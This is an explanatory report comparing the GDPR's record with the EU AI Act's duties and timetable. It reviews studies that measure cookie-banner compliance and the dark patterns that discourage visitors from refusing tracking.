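# What the first years of GDPR compliance predict about AI regulation in practice

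## What do the GDPR and the AI Act ask of organisations, and who enforces them?

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) is the European Union's main law on how organisations may use information about people. It has applied since 25 May 2018, when it replaced a directive from 1995. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers organisations that develop, sell or use artificial intelligence. Its duties take effect in stages, and as of December 2026 most of the heaviest ones do not yet apply. Researchers have had more than eight years to measure what companies changed in practice because of the GDPR and what they changed only on paper. Whether that record predicts anything about the AI Act depends first on what the two laws require and who enforces them.

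### Personal data and the legal bases for using it

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person, including names, location data and online identifiers. Online identifiers can include the number that an advertising company stores in a browser to recognise the same visitor across websites. "Processing" covers almost anything an organisation can do with such data, from collecting it to deleting it. The law also applies to companies with no office in Europe if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

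Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor, such as a hosting company, works on the controller's behalf and has fewer duties. Before it uses personal data, a controller needs at least one of six legal bases. The person may have consented, or the processing may be necessary for a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests or a public task. The controller may also rely on "legitimate interests", its own or a third party's, unless the person's interests and rights override them. The controller does that weighing itself, normally without a regulator's prior approval, so it has considerable discretion.

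### Valid consent, cookies and the Planet49 ruling

The rules on consent leave organisations less discretion, at least on paper. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative act. The controller must be able to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Consent is less likely to count as freely given if a company makes a service conditional on data uses that the service does not need. In the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2017), Europe's privacy regulators jointly described the test as whether people have a genuine choice and can refuse without suffering for it.

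The requirement that websites ask for consent to cookies comes from another law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which the EU amended in 2009. *Cookie consent clarity* (2019), by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that a website needs the user's consent before it uses non-essential cookies to store information on the user's device. A cookie that remembers what is in a shopping basket is essential, but one that tracks the visitor for advertisers is not. The directive takes its definition of consent from general data protection law, which since 2018 has meant the GDPR.

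A case against Planet49, a company that ran promotional lotteries online in Germany, tested that standard. Its entry page had a pre-ticked box accepting advertising cookies. Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued, and the German Federal Court of Justice referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. On 1 October 2019, the EU court ruled that a box users must untick to refuse does not produce valid consent (*Storing cookies requires internet users’ active consent*, 2019). Someone who leaves the box ticked may not have noticed it. Pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count as consent to cookies either, because consent must be specific. The court added that a site must tell users how long its cookies last and whether third parties can read them. These requirements apply even when the cookie contains no personal data.

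The ruling dealt with the default setting. It did not decide whether a consent banner, the notice that asks visitors to accept or refuse tracking, needs a reject option on its first screen. Much of the later argument about banners was about that question.

Planet49 also shows that the consent rule predates the GDPR. The German judges had asked about the ePrivacy directive together with both the 1995 data protection directive and the GDPR, and the Court of Justice of the European Union gave one answer for both. A pre-ticked box therefore failed the European standard before May 2018 as well as after it. The GDPR spelled out the need for an affirmative act and put the burden of proof on the controller, but websites already had to ask before they placed tracking cookies. Penalties changed more. The 1995 directive had left them to each member state, while the GDPR set common ceilings tied to a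 company's worldwide turnover. Researchers who compare websites before and after May 2018 are therefore mostly measuring how organisations responded to the threat of larger penalties and the publicity around it, rather than to a new rule. However, the cookie rule itself still works through national laws, with national penalties, so the GDPR's ceilings apply directly only to what a company does with the personal data it collects.

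### Accountability, fines and regulators

Much of the GDPR's effect inside organisations comes from a single sentence of Article 5, which makes the controller responsible for following the law's principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. Lawyers call this accountability. Several more concrete duties give it shape:

- Controllers keep a written record of their processing: its purposes, the kinds of data and people involved, and who receives the data. The regulator can ask to see it.
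- After a security breach, the controller has 72 hours where feasible to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.
- Before processing that is likely to create a high risk, such as large-scale use of health data, the controller writes a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). This describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and lists the measures against them. If the risk would stay high without further measures, the controller must consult the regulator before it starts.
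- Public bodies, and organisations whose core business involves large-scale monitoring or large-scale use of sensitive data, appoint a data protection officer (DPO). The officer advises, monitors compliance and reports to the highest level of management, which may not instruct the officer on how to do the job or dismiss the officer for doing it.

Each member state has at least one independent data protection authority (DPA) to enforce the GDPR. Anyone can complain to a DPA, and non-profit groups can complain on people's behalf. People can also sue a company directly for damages. If a company processes data across borders, the DPA in the country of its main EU establishment leads the case. This is known as the one-stop shop.

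The GDPR sets two ceilings for fines and, at least in its text, treats misuse of data as more serious than missing paperwork. Failures over records, breach notifications, data protection impact assessments and data protection officers can bring fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the basic principles, the conditions for consent or people's rights, the ceiling is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1 billion for a missing impact assessment and up to €2 billion for tracking people without valid consent.

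Organisations have had to comply with the GDPR since 2018. The European Commission proposed amendments to it on 19 November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) compares these amendments with the existing text.

### The AI Act's four groups of duties

The AI Act's duties depend on what an AI system does and how much harm it could cause. They fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system. When a bank buys credit-scoring software, the bank is the deployer and the software company is the provider. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's duties and dates.

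The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of the internet to build face recognition databases. The Omnibus added the newest ban, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks this ban if its system exists to generate such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to generate such material.

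The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. AI also counts as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product that needs outside certification under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data for quality and bias, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. The provider also needs a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. Before the sale, the system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. Providers do this check themselves for most Annex III uses, and among those uses only biometric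 systems can need an outside body.

A provider can also treat a system listed in Annex III as not high-risk if it judges that the system poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must write down its reasoning, which authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept this registration but shortened it.

Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight. Some, chiefly public bodies and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance, must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment. If a deployer has already addressed the same points in a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, the amended Act lets it refer to that document or include the relevant parts.

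Transparency duties apply to systems that may pose little other risk. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly commentary on the Act, gives chatbots as the standard example, because people may mistake them for humans. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial, and deployers of emotion recognition systems must inform the people exposed to them.

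The AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and often underlie other companies' products. Their providers must document the model, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks, which the European Commission describes as risks of large-scale harm from state-of-the-art models.

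One small duty, concerning AI literacy, applies to all these groups. The Act at first required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support AI literacy, and the new text specifies that they do not have to guarantee any particular level in any individual.

### Who supervises AI

National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, including those on banned practices, high-risk systems and labelling. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of many systems built on such models by the same company or corporate group that made the model, and of AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore generally supervises a chatbot from the company that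 trained the underlying model, while a national authority supervises a hiring tool that a small firm builds on someone else's model. Exceptions keep AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, among other areas, under national supervision.

In the areas it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, order access to systems, make a company's promises legally binding and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach in one of those areas can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

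Article 99 of the AI Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 99 AI Act*, caps fines for banned practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The cap is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to smaller ones. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission itself can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

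### The timetable in December 2026

The Act's high-risk duties under Annex III were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them by 16 months and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year. EU lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The standards matter because a provider that follows them can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

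The dates below come from the amending regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the one for older general-purpose models. That date comes from *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
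| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; marking of output by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
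| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last row reflects a general exemption for older systems. A high-risk system lawfully on the market before the high-risk duties start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling further units of the same model. Only systems meant for public authorities face a final deadline. Other providers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes, which may work against the law's safety aims.

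AI in machinery no longer falls under the AI Act's main requirements. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate EU law on machinery, and these must apply by August 2028.

### Formal and substantive compliance

An organisation can comply with any of these duties formally or substantively. Formal compliance, or box-ticking, means having the document, notice, officer or button that a rule requires, whether or not it reduces the harm the rule is meant to reduce. Substantive compliance means changing what the organisation does in a way that reduces that harm.

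A news website that installs a consent banner with a reject option complies formally with the GDPR. But visitors who click "reject" are no better off if the site still loads the same trackers, meaning third-party code that follows them across different services. The site complies in substance if the trackers stay off. Under the AI Act, a company that sells CV-sorting software could comply formally by assembling a complete risk file and signing the declaration that its product conforms. If its tests showed that the software ranked women below equally qualified men, the company would comply in substance by fixing the fault or withdrawing the product.

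Neither term means the same as obeying the law. Planet49 had a consent box, but the box was invalid. A website can also meet every legal test while nearly all its visitors accept tracking they would rather not have. Documents are still useful, because an engineer who has to write down a risk may decide to fix it, and inspectors need records to examine. There is now a fair amount of evidence on how often the GDPR's paperwork leads to changes in practice.

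Some duties are also easier than others to meet only on paper. A company can satisfy the weakened AI literacy duty with a training course that teaches staff little. The ban on sexual deepfakes is more demanding because, under the Omnibus's recitals, safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the production of such material.

### Why the GDPR's record can serve as evidence

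Experience with the GDPR can help predict how organisations will respond to the AI Act only if there is reason to expect similar behaviour under both laws. Part of that reason is that the laws impose similar duties. Both require organisations to assess their own risks, record the assessment and produce it on request. Deployers may also reuse a DPIA in a fundamental rights assessment, so some will file partly the same text under both laws. If studies show that DPIAs seldom changed a project, that is fairly direct evidence about the likely effect of fundamental rights assessments. How websites that earn money from tracking responded to the GDPR is less direct evidence of how a maker of surgical robots will respond to the AI Act.

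Incentives matter as much. Under either law, producing a document usually costs a company less than giving up a profitable practice. Companies have more reason to rely on paperwork when inspections are rare or when outsiders cannot tell it from a real change in practice. The incentives may be different for AI. An employer that buys hiring software wants it to find good candidates, so the seller has a commercial reason to make it accurate, whereas advertising networks never had a commercial reason to track people less. The seller's reason is weaker when the errors affect rejected applicants, because the buyer never meets them.

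National authorities with limited staff enforce most of the GDPR and will enforce most of the AI Act's high-risk rules, so the DPAs' choice of cases and speed in handling them are relevant. Most DPAs already existed under the 1995 directive, whereas delays in setting up AI authorities were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Enforcement for general-purpose models resembles the GDPR much less, because the Commission supervises their providers centrally and no national authority has to take the lead.

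## How many websites followed the consent rules?

Consent banners are the part of GDPR compliance that outsiders can measure best, because anyone with a browser can check whether a banner has a reject option, while documents such as impact assessments stay in a company's files. Academic estimates of the share of banners that follow the rules range from about 10% to about 50%, and the British regulator's count for the largest UK sites is close to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted. The studies agree more on the direction of change. Reject options became far more common after 2018, but most banners still failed fairly lenient tests in 2024.

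### How researchers measure banners from outside

Researchers first need a list of websites. Most use public popularity rankings such as Tranco, which combines several others, or the Chrome User Experience Report, which draws on the browsing of people who use Google's browser. Global rankings favour international platforms over the newspapers and shops that people in a small country visit, so several teams take the most popular sites under each national domain, such as .dk for Denmark. Results also depend on how popular the sampled sites are. In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) found that among sites that set tracking cookies, 24% of those in the national top 1,000 had no banner, compared with 56% in the least popular group they examined.

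A program called a crawler then opens each site as a browser would and searches the page for a banner. The crawler that Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) built for *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* waited ten seconds and imitated mouse movements, because some banners appear late. It looked for elements that float above the page and stay in place during scrolling, and kept those that contained one of 363 phrases common in European banners. It classified the buttons by comparing their text with 4,081 labels that the researchers had sorted into types such as accept, reject and settings. Some of the sorting required judgement, as when the team counted "accept necessary" as a reject option and "close" as an accept option, although France's regulator treats closing a banner as a refusal.

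The crawler also gave each button a prominence score, based on features such as its size, colour, contrast and border. Two buttons counted as equally prominent if their scores differed by less than 0.5. The researchers chose this threshold partly by inspecting examples on either side of it. The score let them apply one standard to 170,000 banners, but it doesn't measure what a particular visitor notices.

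The last step is to check the tool against human judgement. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the tool's findings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds. A perfect tool scores 1. Against 3,100 hand-labelled screenshots, the 2025 crawler scored 0.99 for finding banners and 0.99 for finding reject options, but only 0.67 for telling whether a checkbox was already ticked. Bouhoula and colleagues, who used machine learning to read the buttons, checked 500 sites by hand. Their tool reported a missing reject button 117 times and was right 107 times, but the sample contained 164 such cases, so it missed more than a third of them. The team designed it to risk missing violations rather than report false ones.

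None of these tests covers the whole law. A crawler cannot easily judge whether a banner's wording is clear, and most studies do not test whether visitors can withdraw consent later. Because the tests check only a minimum standard, the true rate of legal compliance is probably lower than the share of banners that pass.

### Four studies of banners between 2018 and 2024

In September 2019, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, crawled the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK. They analysed the 680 whose banners came from five large consent management platforms (CMPs), the companies that supply ready-made banners. A banner was minimally compliant if it met three conditions:

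- Visitors had to consent by a clear act, such as clicking a button, rather than by scrolling or staying on the site.
- Refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything.
- No optional box was ticked in advance.

Only 80 sites, or 11.8%, met all three conditions. Half of all the sites studied had no button for refusing everything, and only 12.6% made refusing as easy as accepting. Pre-ticked options appeared on 56.2% of sites, and 32.5% treated something other than a clear choice as consent. The 11.8% figure depends heavily on the sample, because 73 of the 80 compliant sites used the same supplier, Quantcast.

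Bouhoula and colleagues set out to remove this dependence on a few suppliers. They listed 97,090 sites popular in 15 countries and successfully crawled 85,443 of them, in eleven languages. Their crawler also used the banners. Where the buttons allowed, it accepted, refused, closed the banner, saved the default settings or did nothing, each on a separate visit, and recorded which cookies the site then set. They found at least one potential violation on 72.2% of the sites. The more specific results each have their own base:

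- Of 64,828 sites that set tracking cookies, 32.0% had no banner.
- Of 33,431 banners with an accept button, 56.7% had no reject button.
- Of 48,843 sites with a banner, 73.4% set tracking cookies before the visitor had chosen anything.
- Of 16,231 sites with a reject button, 65.4% set tracking cookies after the visitor had refused.

The broadest study, by Nouwens and colleagues (2025), covers the most popular sites under the national domains of 31 countries, the European Economic Area and the UK, with up to 10,000 sites per country. Its crawler collected data from 254,148 sites between August and September 2024 and found a consent banner on 67% of them. On the first screen, 88% of the banners had an accept option and 45% had a reject option.

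To count as minimally compliant, a banner had to show the accept and reject options with similar prominence on the first screen, let users consent to some purposes and not others, and leave optional purposes off by default. Only 15% of banners passed, or about a tenth of all the sites crawled. The share ranged from 28% in Spain to 3% in Slovenia.

These three studies are snapshots. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the change over time by replaying old copies of web pages from two internet archives. They examined 11,364 sites from 30 countries at 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024. For the trend in banner options, they used the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, so newly added banners do not affect it. The share of those sites offering both an accept and a reject option rose from 2.94% (73 sites) to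 30.66% (760 sites) over the six years. It grew fastest in 2022 and in the first nine months of 2024.

### Why the figures differ

The four headline results answer different questions, as the table shows.

| Study | Data | What the percentage counts | What a pass required | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues, 2020 | September 2019 | 680 UK banners from five CMPs | Clear act of consent, refusal in as few clicks as acceptance, nothing pre-ticked | 11.8% |
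| Bouhoula and colleagues | Site list from March 2023 | 85,443 sites, with or without a banner | No potential violation in the banner or the cookies | 27.8% |
| Nouwens and colleagues, 2025 | August–September 2024 | 169,901 banners | Accept and reject on the first screen with similar prominence, choice between purposes, nothing pre-ticked | 15% |
| Dimova and colleagues | September 2024 | 2,479 sites that always had a banner | Accept and reject options on any screen | 30.66% |

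The results of the two Nouwens studies, 11.8% in 2019 and 15% in 2024, probably understate the change because the later test was harder. The 2019 test ignored colour and size and did not require a choice between purposes. The closest common measure is whether a visitor can refuse as quickly as accept. In 2019, 12.6% of the banners allowed that, and in 2024, 45% had a reject option on the first screen. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a rise of that size.

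The choice of denominator can change a result by ten points within a single study. In Bouhoula and colleagues' sample, 16,231 of the 48,843 sites with a banner had a reject button, which is 33%. Among banners with an accept button, 56.7% had no reject button, so about 43% had one. The two shares differ because the crawler could not find an accept button on many banners.

The count also depends on how far into the banner researchers look. In 2025 Nouwens and colleagues counted only reject options on the first screen, because regulators generally expect both accept and reject options there and few visitors go further. Dimova and colleagues counted a reject option on any screen, including one behind a settings page. Their looser test should have produced the higher figure, yet they found reject options on 31% of banners, while Nouwens and colleagues found them on 45% at almost the same time.

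Missed banners are one possible reason for the gap. When Dimova and colleagues checked 500 sites by hand, they found that their method had detected only 53.2% of the visible banners. The archives had saved the pages from American addresses, and some of the code that loads banners was missing. However, Bouhoula and colleagues got a similar figure, 33%, on live sites with the crawler that Dimova and colleagues later adapted. This suggests that how the crawler recognises reject options matters at least as much as the use of archives. In the 2025 study, 27% of the reject options had labels such as "accept only necessary cookies". Without those options, the share of banners with a reject option would fall from 45% to about 33%. If the other crawler classified many such labels differently, that could explain most of the gap.

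The level of compliance in Dimova and colleagues' results is therefore uncertain, but the upward trend is more reliable because they used the same tool at every date. Their method missed a growing share of the banners supplied by CMPs, from 41% in 2018 to 50% in 2024, but the missed banners came from many suppliers. The misses would have to be very lopsided to make a small change look like a tenfold increase.

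Researchers also disagree about what to observe. An earlier study of sites using an advertising industry consent standard checked which choice each site recorded as the visitor's answer, and found that 10% registered consent before the visitor made a choice. Bouhoula and colleagues examined sites using the same standard but checked which cookies each site set, and they put the figure at 85.6%.

### Denmark on two measures

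Denmark shows how much a ranking can depend on the definition. The first row of the table comes from Dimova and colleagues, and the other rows come from the 2025 study by Nouwens and colleagues.

| Share of banners, unless stated | Denmark | Spain | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option on any screen | 60.61% | 43.24% | 30.66% |
| Reject option on the first screen | 72% | 58% | 45% |
| Median prominence score, accept and reject | 2.05 and 1.25 | 1.55 and 1.13 | 1.61 and 1.02 |
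| Settings option on the first screen | 24% | 65% | 54% |
| Checkboxes for purposes on the first screen | 53% | 8% | 16% |
| Minimally compliant | 17% | 28% | 15% |

Danish banners rank first on both measures of reject options. On the full test of minimal compliance, Spain ranks first and Denmark ranks twelfth of the 31 countries, two points above the average.

The main reason is probably how the buttons look. Danish accept buttons are the most prominent of any country's, and their median score exceeds that of refuse buttons by 0.80, when a gap of up to 0.5 counts as equal. In Spain the gap is 0.42. These medians cover all banners, so they don't show how many individual banners fail, but they clearly support this explanation. The Danish regulator is also one of the few with a stated view on colour, and considers a green accept button an unlawful nudge. A lack of choice between purposes is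 a less likely explanation, because although few Danish banners have a settings button, more than half put the checkboxes on the first screen.

The 60.61% figure also needs caution because it represents only 40 of 66 sites. Dimova and colleagues' tool found banners on only 112 of 500 Danish sites, and only 66 had one throughout the six years. A random sample of 66 has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Denmark still ranked first for reject options in the 2025 crawl, which found banners on 75% of Danish sites, so its lead looks real. Visitors to Danish sites are more likely than visitors anywhere else in the study to find a reject option straight away, but it will often be fainter than the accept button.

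### Measurements since late 2024

In *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025) labelled screenshots by hand to avoid missing banners. In December 2024 they visited 1,009 EU and UK sites from an address in Paris. They found banners on 68.2% of the sites, close to the 67% that Nouwens and colleagues had found a few months earlier. But 60.6% of the banners had accept and reject buttons on the first screen, compared with 45% in the earlier study, and Grossman and colleagues rated 44.9% fully compliant, compared with 15%.

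The difference is partly due to the sample, since half of these sites were among the 500 most popular under EU and UK domains. The definition of compliance affects the rate more, because Grossman and colleagues left button prominence out of it and measured that separately. They used a computer vision model that estimates which parts of an image draw the eye, and found that 38% of compliant banners made the accept button stand out. If that rate held for the EU and UK sites, about 28% of their banners would be compliant without making the accept button stand out. The true share is probably lower, because EU sites emphasized the accept button more often than sites elsewhere.

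The newest count comes from Clarke and Mehrnezhad's *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026). In May 2026 they ran a crawler from the UK on a global list of sites and reached 2,061, of which 1,058 showed a cookie banner. Half of those banners failed, 33% because they had no direct way to refuse and another 17% because their reject option was fainter than the accept button. Some of the sites without a banner may not need one, because they set only essential cookies or fall outside UK law.

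Clarke and Mehrnezhad attribute the gap between their 50% pass rate and earlier, lower results, such as the 15%, to differences in method. They judged only the design of the banner, while some earlier teams also checked whether the cookies matched what the site had declared. They also passed banners that offered no choice between purposes. If they had required that choice, as the 2025 study did, 422 of the 1,058 banners (40%) would have passed, which is still well above 15%. Some of the remaining gap could be real improvement over two years, but the global list of sites and the simpler test of prominence make it impossible to say how much.

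*When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) uses a wider definition of failure. It tested 14,000 sites in the EU, the US and a global ranking for nineteen dark patterns, nine of which had not been measured this way before. The new ones include charging visitors who refuse tracking and making consent hard to withdraw. The paper reports that sites often obstruct withdrawal and often set cookies before visitors consent or after they refuse. A banner with two equal buttons could still fail any of these tests. Some of the added tests, however, go beyond clear legal duties. For example, a banner is marked down if its first screen does not explain what cookies are, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge the law does not always require.

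The highest compliance figure by far comes from a regulator, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2025), which reported in December 2025 that 979 of the UK's top 1,000 websites had passed its checks. It tested whether sites set advertising cookies before visitors chose, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether advertising cookies appeared without consent. These checks are stricter than most academic ones because they cover the cookies as well as the banner, but they are narrower because they concern only advertising and the published criteria do not mention button colours or a choice between purposes.

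Of the 979 sites that passed, only 415 did so without intervention. The other 564 passed after the regulator had contacted them about their failures. The total uses each site's most recent result, so the results come from different dates. In the 2025 study by Nouwens and colleagues, which included much less popular sites, 21% of British banners were minimally compliant. Both figures can be correct, but neither describes the British web as a whole.

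### Which failures shrank and which persisted

Pre-ticked boxes declined most clearly. In September 2019, the month before the Planet49 ruling against them, 56.2% of the British banners had them. By 2024, they appeared on 3% of banners in Nouwens and colleagues' data and 1.3% of those on the EU and UK sites that Grossman and colleagues labelled by hand.

Part of that fall reflects where researchers looked. The 2019 crawl included the settings pages behind the first screen, while both 2024 studies examined only the first screen, where most banners have no checkboxes. Among banners with checkboxes, 17% still had at least one optional purpose ticked in advance, and in the Netherlands 40% did. The 2025 crawler also detected pre-ticked boxes less reliably than any other feature. Pre-ticked boxes have become rare on the first screen, but there is much less evidence about the settings pages.

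Banners that only announce the use of cookies have probably also become less common. In 2019, nearly a third of the British sites inferred consent from actions such as scrolling or simply visiting. In 2024, 9% of banners in the 31 countries gave visitors no options. By May 2026, 5% of banners in Clarke and Mehrnezhad's sample let visitors only read or dismiss them. The definitions differ, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

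Fewer banners lacked a reject option over time, but this remained the most frequent failure. Grossman and colleagues compared results for 389 German sites that another team had checked by hand in 2021 and again in 2022. The share of banners with both accept and reject buttons on the first screen rose from 15.3% to 47.8%. In 2024, more than half of the banners in the 31-country study still had no reject option on the first screen, and a third of those in the May 2026 sample had no direct way to refuse.

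As more banners gained a reject option, its visibility became a larger part of the problem. In the 31-country study, 24% of all banners had a reject option that was harder to see than the accept option, which is more than half of the banners that had a reject option. In the May 2026 sample, about a quarter of the banners with a reject option made it harder to see. The two teams measured prominence differently, so the lower share may not reflect a decline in the practice.

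Grossman and colleagues conclude that most websites comply quickly once a ruling declares a design unlawful, and that questionable designs spread where no such ruling exists. Pre-ticked boxes have nearly disappeared from the first screens of banners, which supports this conclusion. The evidence on reject options fits it less well. France's regulator fined Google and Facebook at the end of 2021 for making it harder to refuse than to accept, but more than two and a half years later most European banners still had no reject option on the first screen.

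## How did consent banners meet the form of the law and miss its purpose?

A reject option protects visitors only if they use it and the website complies. Experiments and traffic data show that most people who would refuse with one click don't refuse when it takes more. In a 2024 test, most sites kept using at least one cookie that the visitor had refused. Other sites make consent hard to withdraw or charge people who refuse. Some of these practices are clear violations and others are probably lawful, but in each case a site can display a banner that looks compliant while giving visitors little of the control that the law was meant to provide.

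### Refusal on a second screen

Nouwens and colleagues' 2020 study also included a field experiment with 40 people. Participants installed a browser extension that added a consent pop-up to every fourth page they opened during normal browsing. The pop-ups came in eight designs modelled on those of large consent management platforms. Each participant saw every design several times, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers across designs.

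Removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22.0 percentage points when the pop-up blocked the page, and by 23.1 points when it was a strip that left the page usable. Participants could still refuse through a "more options" link, but 93.1% of interactions never went beyond the first screen. Consent fell by 9 to 20 points when the first screen listed the purposes of tracking, the companies involved or both.

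The experiment is good evidence of cause and effect, but weaker evidence of how often Europeans refuse. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and all lived in the US. The researchers told them to answer according to their preferences, which visitors in a hurry may not do. The estimate for the blocking pop-up is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 29 points.

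*I Refuse if You Let Me* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2023) used far more data, from real visitors. It analysed the logs of a CMP that served 434 websites and recorded over 4 million answers between July and early October 2022. On 25 August, the CMP added a "Reject All" button to the first screen, but only for visitors from countries under the GDPR or the UK's equivalent. Until then, those visitors had to open a settings window and switch off the optional cookies to refuse them.

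Among these visitors, the refusal rate rose from 3.49% to 20.56%. It did not change significantly in other regions, where the banner stayed the same. Depending on the region, 1 to 4% of visitors refused when refusing took more than one click, compared with about 21% when it took one.

These figures have several limits. About 93% of the answers came from Latin America and only 71,640 from countries under the GDPR. The rates are averages across sites, so a small shop counts as much as a large portal, and they include people who refused only some cookies. The CMP also gained customers during the study, so the sites before and after the change were not identical. But the jump came when the button appeared, and these limits seem unlikely to explain an almost sixfold increase.

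The button had roughly the same effect in the experiment (22 to 23 points) as in the logs (17 points), but the overall refusal rates differed. In the experiment, 34% of all answers were "reject all", even though some designs hid that button. Participants were told to follow their preferences, which probably made them more careful than ordinary visitors.

A worked example shows what the difference means for one site. Suppose that 100,000 people from countries under the GDPR answer its banner:

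- With a one-click reject button, 20,560 of them refuse some or all optional cookies.
- With refusal behind a settings window, 3,490 do.

Hiding the button therefore removes 17,070 refusals, or 83% of those visitors would otherwise have made. All 17,070 people could have found the option, so the site can say it offered them a choice. Jha and colleagues' rates for Portugal imply about 13,200 lost refusals, and their rates for Germany and the UK imply about 17,000. None of these figures include people who ignore the banner.

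### Unequal buttons and pre-ticked boxes

When both buttons are on the first screen, a site can still steer visitors through colour, size and position. *Circumvention by design* (Soe, Nordberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier field study of 80,000 visitors to a shopping site, in which highlighting the accept button and pre-ticking boxes both strongly affected whether people accepted. According to Nouwens and colleagues, acceptance in that study rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the site selected the options in advance. This is by far the largest effect in these experiments, but the Planet49 ruling outlawed pre-ticked boxes, and they have nearly vanished from first screens.

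Grossman and colleagues doubt that experiments can measure the subtler cues. Many have small samples, and participants may click "accept" out of habit or because they trust the researchers with their data. The team therefore used its computer vision model to measure the buttons rather than people's responses to them. The model flagged 38% of compliant banners, while a check for highlighting alone would have flagged 27%. The model also detected differences in size and position, and refusals shown as a text link beside a solid accept button. A regulator that banned only brightly coloured accept buttons could therefore miss more than a quarter of the banners the model flagged.

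The model does not show how many refusals a faint button prevents. A faint button probably prevents fewer than a hidden one, because visitors can still refuse in one click.

EU websites were 48.3% more likely than others to make the accept button stand out. Grossman and colleagues interpret this as a response to regulation, with site operators who had to add a reject button looking for lawful ways to keep people from using it. The comparison can't prove that motive, but the motive is consistent with another of their results, that 13.9% of EU websites changed their banner design when visited from a US address. Many operators evidently adjust their banners to the law they expect to apply.

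### Labels that obscure the choice

In July 2019, Soe and colleagues examined the consent notices of 300 news outlets by hand, because software has trouble judging whether wording is misleading. They looked for dark patterns, designs that steer people towards a choice they would otherwise be less likely to make, and found at least one in every notice. When they checked again in April 2020, only three sites had none.

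Sites most often obstructed refusal by putting the option on a separate page behind a vague label such as "find out more", where people who wanted to refuse had little reason to expect it. Some sites also asked people who had opted out to reconsider. Norway's TV2 did this in a second message, which explained that advertising paid for its content.

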